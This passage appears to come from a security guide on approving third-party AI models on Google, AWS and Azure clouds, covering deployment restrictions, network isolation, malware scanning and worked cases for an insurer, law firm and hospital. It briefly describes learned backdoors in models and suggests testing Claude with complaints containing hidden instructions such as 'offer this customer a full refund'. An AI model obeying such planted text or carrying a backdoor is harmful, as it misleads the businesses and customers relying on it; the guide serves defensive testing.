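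The work of patching a customer-hosted model differs by platform. Google issues new versions of its containers as people find flaws in them, but the customer must either configure its services to use the latest version or upgrade by hand. An endpoint set up a year ago and forgotten may still run an old version. For Foundry's older hub-based projects, Microsoft updates its supported container images every two weeks and automatically updates the operating system underneath an endpoint, but the customer still chooses the container version. Staying on one version makes results easier to reproduce, but the container accumulates known flaws, so someone has to be responsible for deciding when to update it.

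### Limiting which models staff can deploy

Approving a model achieves little if a colleague can deploy an unapproved one. All three companies let an administrator restrict which models users can deploy, but the customer has to set up the restrictions.

Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* says that all models and actions are allowed for anyone with permission to use the platform, unless an administrator sets a policy. The administrator can set one for an organization, a folder or a single project with the `vertexai.allowedModels` setting. Each entry names a model and an action, which can be `predict` (use it through Google's API), `deploy` or `tune`. An allow list is safer than a deny list because a deny list lets through every model Google adds later.

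The policy has some gaps:

- It can hold at most 500 entries, and each must name one model. An administrator can't block all third-party models with a single rule.
- A project's policy can override the organization's if someone configures it to do so.
- It doesn't apply to models in the platform's Model Registry, so it may not stop a team from registering and deploying a model that it downloaded elsewhere.
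- Google's examples identify a model by publisher and name, without a commit or hash, so the policy would not by itself stop someone from deploying different files under an approved name.

Bedrock also used to require customers to enable each model on a Model Access page. AWS ended that requirement on 15 October 2025 and made all serverless models available by default in its commercial regions (*Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*, 2025). The page no longer exists, and AWS tells customers who relied on it to write access policies instead (*Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*). An older approval that cites the page as a safeguard is therefore out of date.

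Those policies are easy to get wrong. The first time someone calls a third-party model, Bedrock subscribes the account in the background, and the call counts as agreement to the developer's licence. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, denying permission to subscribe will not by itself block that first call. The administrator needs to deny `bedrock:InvokeModel`, and should do so before anyone has read the licence. AWS recommends a rule that blocks everything except named models, since a list of forbidden models needs an update whenever a new one appears.

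Bedrock also has a second endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`, with its own permissions. A rule that covers only `bedrock:` actions probably doesn't restrict access to it. According to AWS, API keys work on both endpoints, so an administrator who wants to block their use has to deny two separate actions.

AWS's *Private curated hubs for foundation model access control in JumpStart* describes how an administrator can create a private hub that contains only approved models. The public hub, which offers every available JumpStart foundation model, stays open until the administrator removes access to it with a policy that AWS supplies in *Remove access to the SageMaker Public models hub*. Private hubs are available in only 11 commercial regions, according to AWS's *Admin guide for private model hubs in Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*, so a company working elsewhere has to rely on ordinary permissions.

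Microsoft offers a built-in Azure Policy called "Cognitive Services Deployments should only use approved Registry Models". Microsoft doesn't state a default in its instructions, but the policy has no effect until an administrator assigns it, so a customer should assume that until then, staff with deployment rights can deploy any model. The administrator supplies lists of approved publishers and model IDs. The IDs can include the version number, which makes this policy more precise than Google's. Microsoft notes that the policy also limits the model router, a Foundry feature that chooses a model for each request.

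Microsoft recommends testing the policy by waiting at least 15 minutes and then trying to deploy a model that isn't approved. If the deployment succeeds, the policy may be set to "Audit", which doesn't block anything, instead of "Deny". The test should also include an unapproved model from an approved publisher, because Microsoft doesn't explain whether a model has to match both the model list and the publisher list or only one. If one is enough, approving a publisher would approve all of its models.

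### Isolating the endpoint

Network isolation is probably the best protection against a malicious file that every scanner has missed. SageMaker's containers can reach the internet by default. If the customer sets `EnableNetworkIsolation` to true when creating the model, the container can't make outbound calls, even to AWS's own storage, and it receives no AWS credentials. SageMaker still downloads the model files, but outside the container, as AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) explains. With this setting on, the marketing team's free model would have had no AWS keys to steal and no way to send anything to an outside server.

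AWS requires isolation for models from AWS Marketplace and for endpoints that a customer registers with Bedrock Marketplace. This requirement doesn't cover every open model in JumpStart, so the customer should check the setting on each one. AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for SageMaker AI* includes an automatic check, SageMaker.5, that fails any hosted model with isolation turned off. A dated copy of the result is good evidence for an approval file.

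The customer can instead put the endpoint in a private network and restrict its traffic there. This is more flexible, but AWS warns that customers can configure it incorrectly.

On Foundry, the choice of collection affects how tightly a customer can isolate a model. Microsoft says customers can deploy models from the newer Hugging Face collection in a private network with no outbound access. In an older hub-based project, a customer can allow all outbound traffic or only approved destinations. Microsoft says Hugging Face models need extra outbound rules under the stricter setting. Hostile code might use the access those rules allow to send data out, for example by uploading it to the attacker's own repository on the Hugging Face Hub.

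Isolating the container does not stop hostile code inside it from reading prompts and changing answers. It also does not stop a learned backdoor, because a fraudulent "approve" leaves the endpoint as a normal answer.

Permissions matter most when a container has credentials. Each endpoint should have its own identity, which can read the folder that holds its model, write its logs and do nothing else. Teams often reuse an identity from an earlier project because it already works, which can give the endpoint access it doesn't need. For a provider-hosted model, the customer should examine the identity of the application that receives the answers. If that application sends Claude's emails automatically instead of leaving drafts for a person to send, a bad answer goes straight to the recipient.

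### Scanning models in the customer's own workspace

Microsoft Defender's scanner for customers' own models entered preview in April 2026 and was still in preview in June. It covers most common formats, including pickle, safetensors, ONNX and GGUF. *New innovations in Microsoft Defender* (parulseth, 2026) says the scanner also identifies "embedded backdoors", which an approval should again record as "backdoors in code".

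Because the automatic scan runs once a week, a model uploaded and deployed on the same day could run for several days before Defender scans it. Microsoft also provides a command-line tool that scans a model while a team is building its software. parulseth describes using this tool to stop teams from deploying unscanned models, which makes it more useful than the weekly scan for approvals.

Microsoft doesn't support this scan for workspaces that use a private link, but customers who use one could try scanning the files with the command-line tool before moving them in. In June Microsoft said developers could inspect models "whether platform-native or bring-your-own", but its documentation describes scans only of custom models that customers upload. Customers who deploy straight from the catalog should therefore check that the model appears in Defender's results.

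The preview adds no charge to the Defender for AI Services plan, but Microsoft may change the licensing after the preview and turn the feature off for some customers. Someone should add a reminder to the approval record to check that the feature is still running. Customers on AWS or Google Cloud can run an open-source scanner on downloaded files, but they should account for the malicious files these scanners miss.

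### Questions to put to the cloud provider in writing

Before approving a model, the customer should send the provider these questions and keep the reply:

1. Which files did you scan for this model, on what date, and what is the hash of each file?
2. Which scanner and version did you use, what did it report, and did anyone overrule a warning?
3. If the scanner reaches no verdict on a file, do you still list the model?
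4. What share of known malicious files does the scanner miss?
5. Has anyone tested this model for learned backdoors, and if so, how?
6. Does a deployment load your stored copy or fetch the files from somewhere else? Does a version number always refer to the same files?
7. How often do you rescan models that are already in the catalog?
8. If you withdraw a model, how do you tell customers who are running it, how quickly, and do you give the reason?
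9. Who runs the weights, who stores the prompts and who can read them?

The hashes are the most useful thing to ask for, because the customer can compare them with the files it reviewed. The question about withdrawal is also important, because a provider may remove a model for commercial reasons or because it found malware, and the customer can't tell which from the missing entry alone.

A small customer may get a link to the documentation, or no reply. It should then assume that the provider does not do the check. The customer can still use the model, but someone in the organization has to do the check or accept the risk by name.

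### A Claude model on Bedrock

An insurer wants Claude to draft replies to complaints. Anthropic sells the model and AWS runs it, so the insurer can't scan the files or patch the container itself and relies on AWS to do both. Its trust in the model depends on Anthropic, an established company whose published tests the insurer can read.

Before its first call, the insurer has to submit a form describing the intended use, unless it uses the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint. AWS grants access as soon as the insurer submits the form, so this is not a vetting step. If the insurer submits it from the organization's management account, the approval extends to every other account in the organization. The complaints team's request could therefore also give the claims department access to Claude, unless an access policy prevents it.

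On both endpoints, the insurer should allow only the exact model version it has tested. In AWS's sample policy, the identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a release date, so a rule can specify the exact version. Anthropic similarly advises teams that use its coding tool through Bedrock to pin the model version before a rollout.

The insurer still needs to find out whether Claude answers complaints well. It could have Claude draft replies to 200 old complaints and ask experienced staff to mark any reply that misstates a policy or promises money. It should include a few complaints with instructions hidden in the text, such as "offer this customer a full refund", because real customers may try that.

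The insurer can reasonably approve this use if a person reads every reply before it goes out. It should repeat the test before moving to a new version. Sending replies automatically should require a new decision, because the human reader is the main protection against a bad answer and the standard contracts would let the insurer recover very little of a loss.

### An unscanned embedding model on Foundry

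A law firm wants to search its old case files with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small model that Ng asked about in 2025. It is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that software can find other texts with similar meanings. The model's card has no scan mark, and the firm plans to use managed compute.

The missing scan mark matters less than which registry is in the model's ID. Ng's link led to the older `HuggingFace` registry, but the model may also be in `azure-huggingface`. Together, Microsoft's stored copy, the safetensors rule and a network with no outbound access would protect the firm from a malicious file better than a scan mark would.

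If only the older entry exists, the firm should download the model at a specific commit, check that the weights are in safetensors format, and upload that copy to its own workspace. Defender can scan the copy there if the workspace doesn't use a private link. This takes an engineer perhaps a day, and the firm no longer depends on a name that somebody else could claim.

An embedding model doesn't write anything, so the firm needn't worry about abusive answers. Microsoft doesn't offer content filtering for embedding models on its serverless service anyway. The likelier problem is a search that misses an important document. The firm can test for this with 100 searches for which its lawyers already know the right document:

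success rate = searches with the right document in the top ten results ÷ all test searches

If the current system finds 85 of the 100 and the new model finds 93, the firm has a good reason to switch. If the new model finds only 70, it is unsuitable even if it passes every security check.

Fixing the version is especially important here because the firm will store the lists of numbers for all its documents, and numbers from a different model are generally not comparable with them. An automatic upgrade could therefore make the search worse without producing an error. The firm should set `NoAutoUpgrade`, record the retirement date, and plan to reprocess all its documents when it changes models.

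With those settings, the firm can approve the model from `azure-huggingface` without waiting for Microsoft to scan it. It should not approve a direct deployment from the older registry, because the files could change between the review and the next deployment.

### A Model Garden entry marked suspicious

The hospital's data team still wants to use the model for sorting radiology reports, but its catalog entry carries a warning. An administrator should block the `deploy` action for that model until somebody has done the thorough review that Google Cloud recommends, so that the decision doesn't depend on everyone noticing the warning.

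The warning alone is weak evidence that anyone has attacked the model. In Ali and Case's sample, only about 1 in 70 flagged models was malicious, and many honest developers use remote code, which can also trigger Google's warning. But 1 in 70 is a high risk for software that will handle patients' records, and the hospital can often avoid it easily. The team should first look for a similar model in safetensors format with no warning, and test both on the same reports. If the alternative does nearly as well, the hospital should use it and need not investigate the flagged model further.

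If there is no good alternative, a reviewer can look up the scan results for each file on Hugging Face, where the JFrog report may show what the code does. The reviewer needs to identify the exact function that caused the warning and explain why the model needs it, not just say that the warning is probably a false alarm.

Someone with the right skills should then load the model on an isolated machine that holds no patient data and watch for attempts to open network connections or read unrelated files. A clean result is not conclusive, because hostile code can delay acting or stay inactive when it detects a test environment. If the weights can be converted to safetensors, the hospital should deploy the converted copy, which leaves out any code in the original weights file. That copy would probably be stored in Model Registry, which the Model Garden policy does not cover, so the hospital also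 needs to restrict who can deploy from there.

The hospital should refuse the model as it stands. It could reconsider if the reviewer explains the warning in writing, the team deploys the reviewed copy on an isolated endpoint, and the model passes a test on the hospital's own reports. If nobody at the hospital can do that review, it should still refuse the model, even if the demonstration went well.
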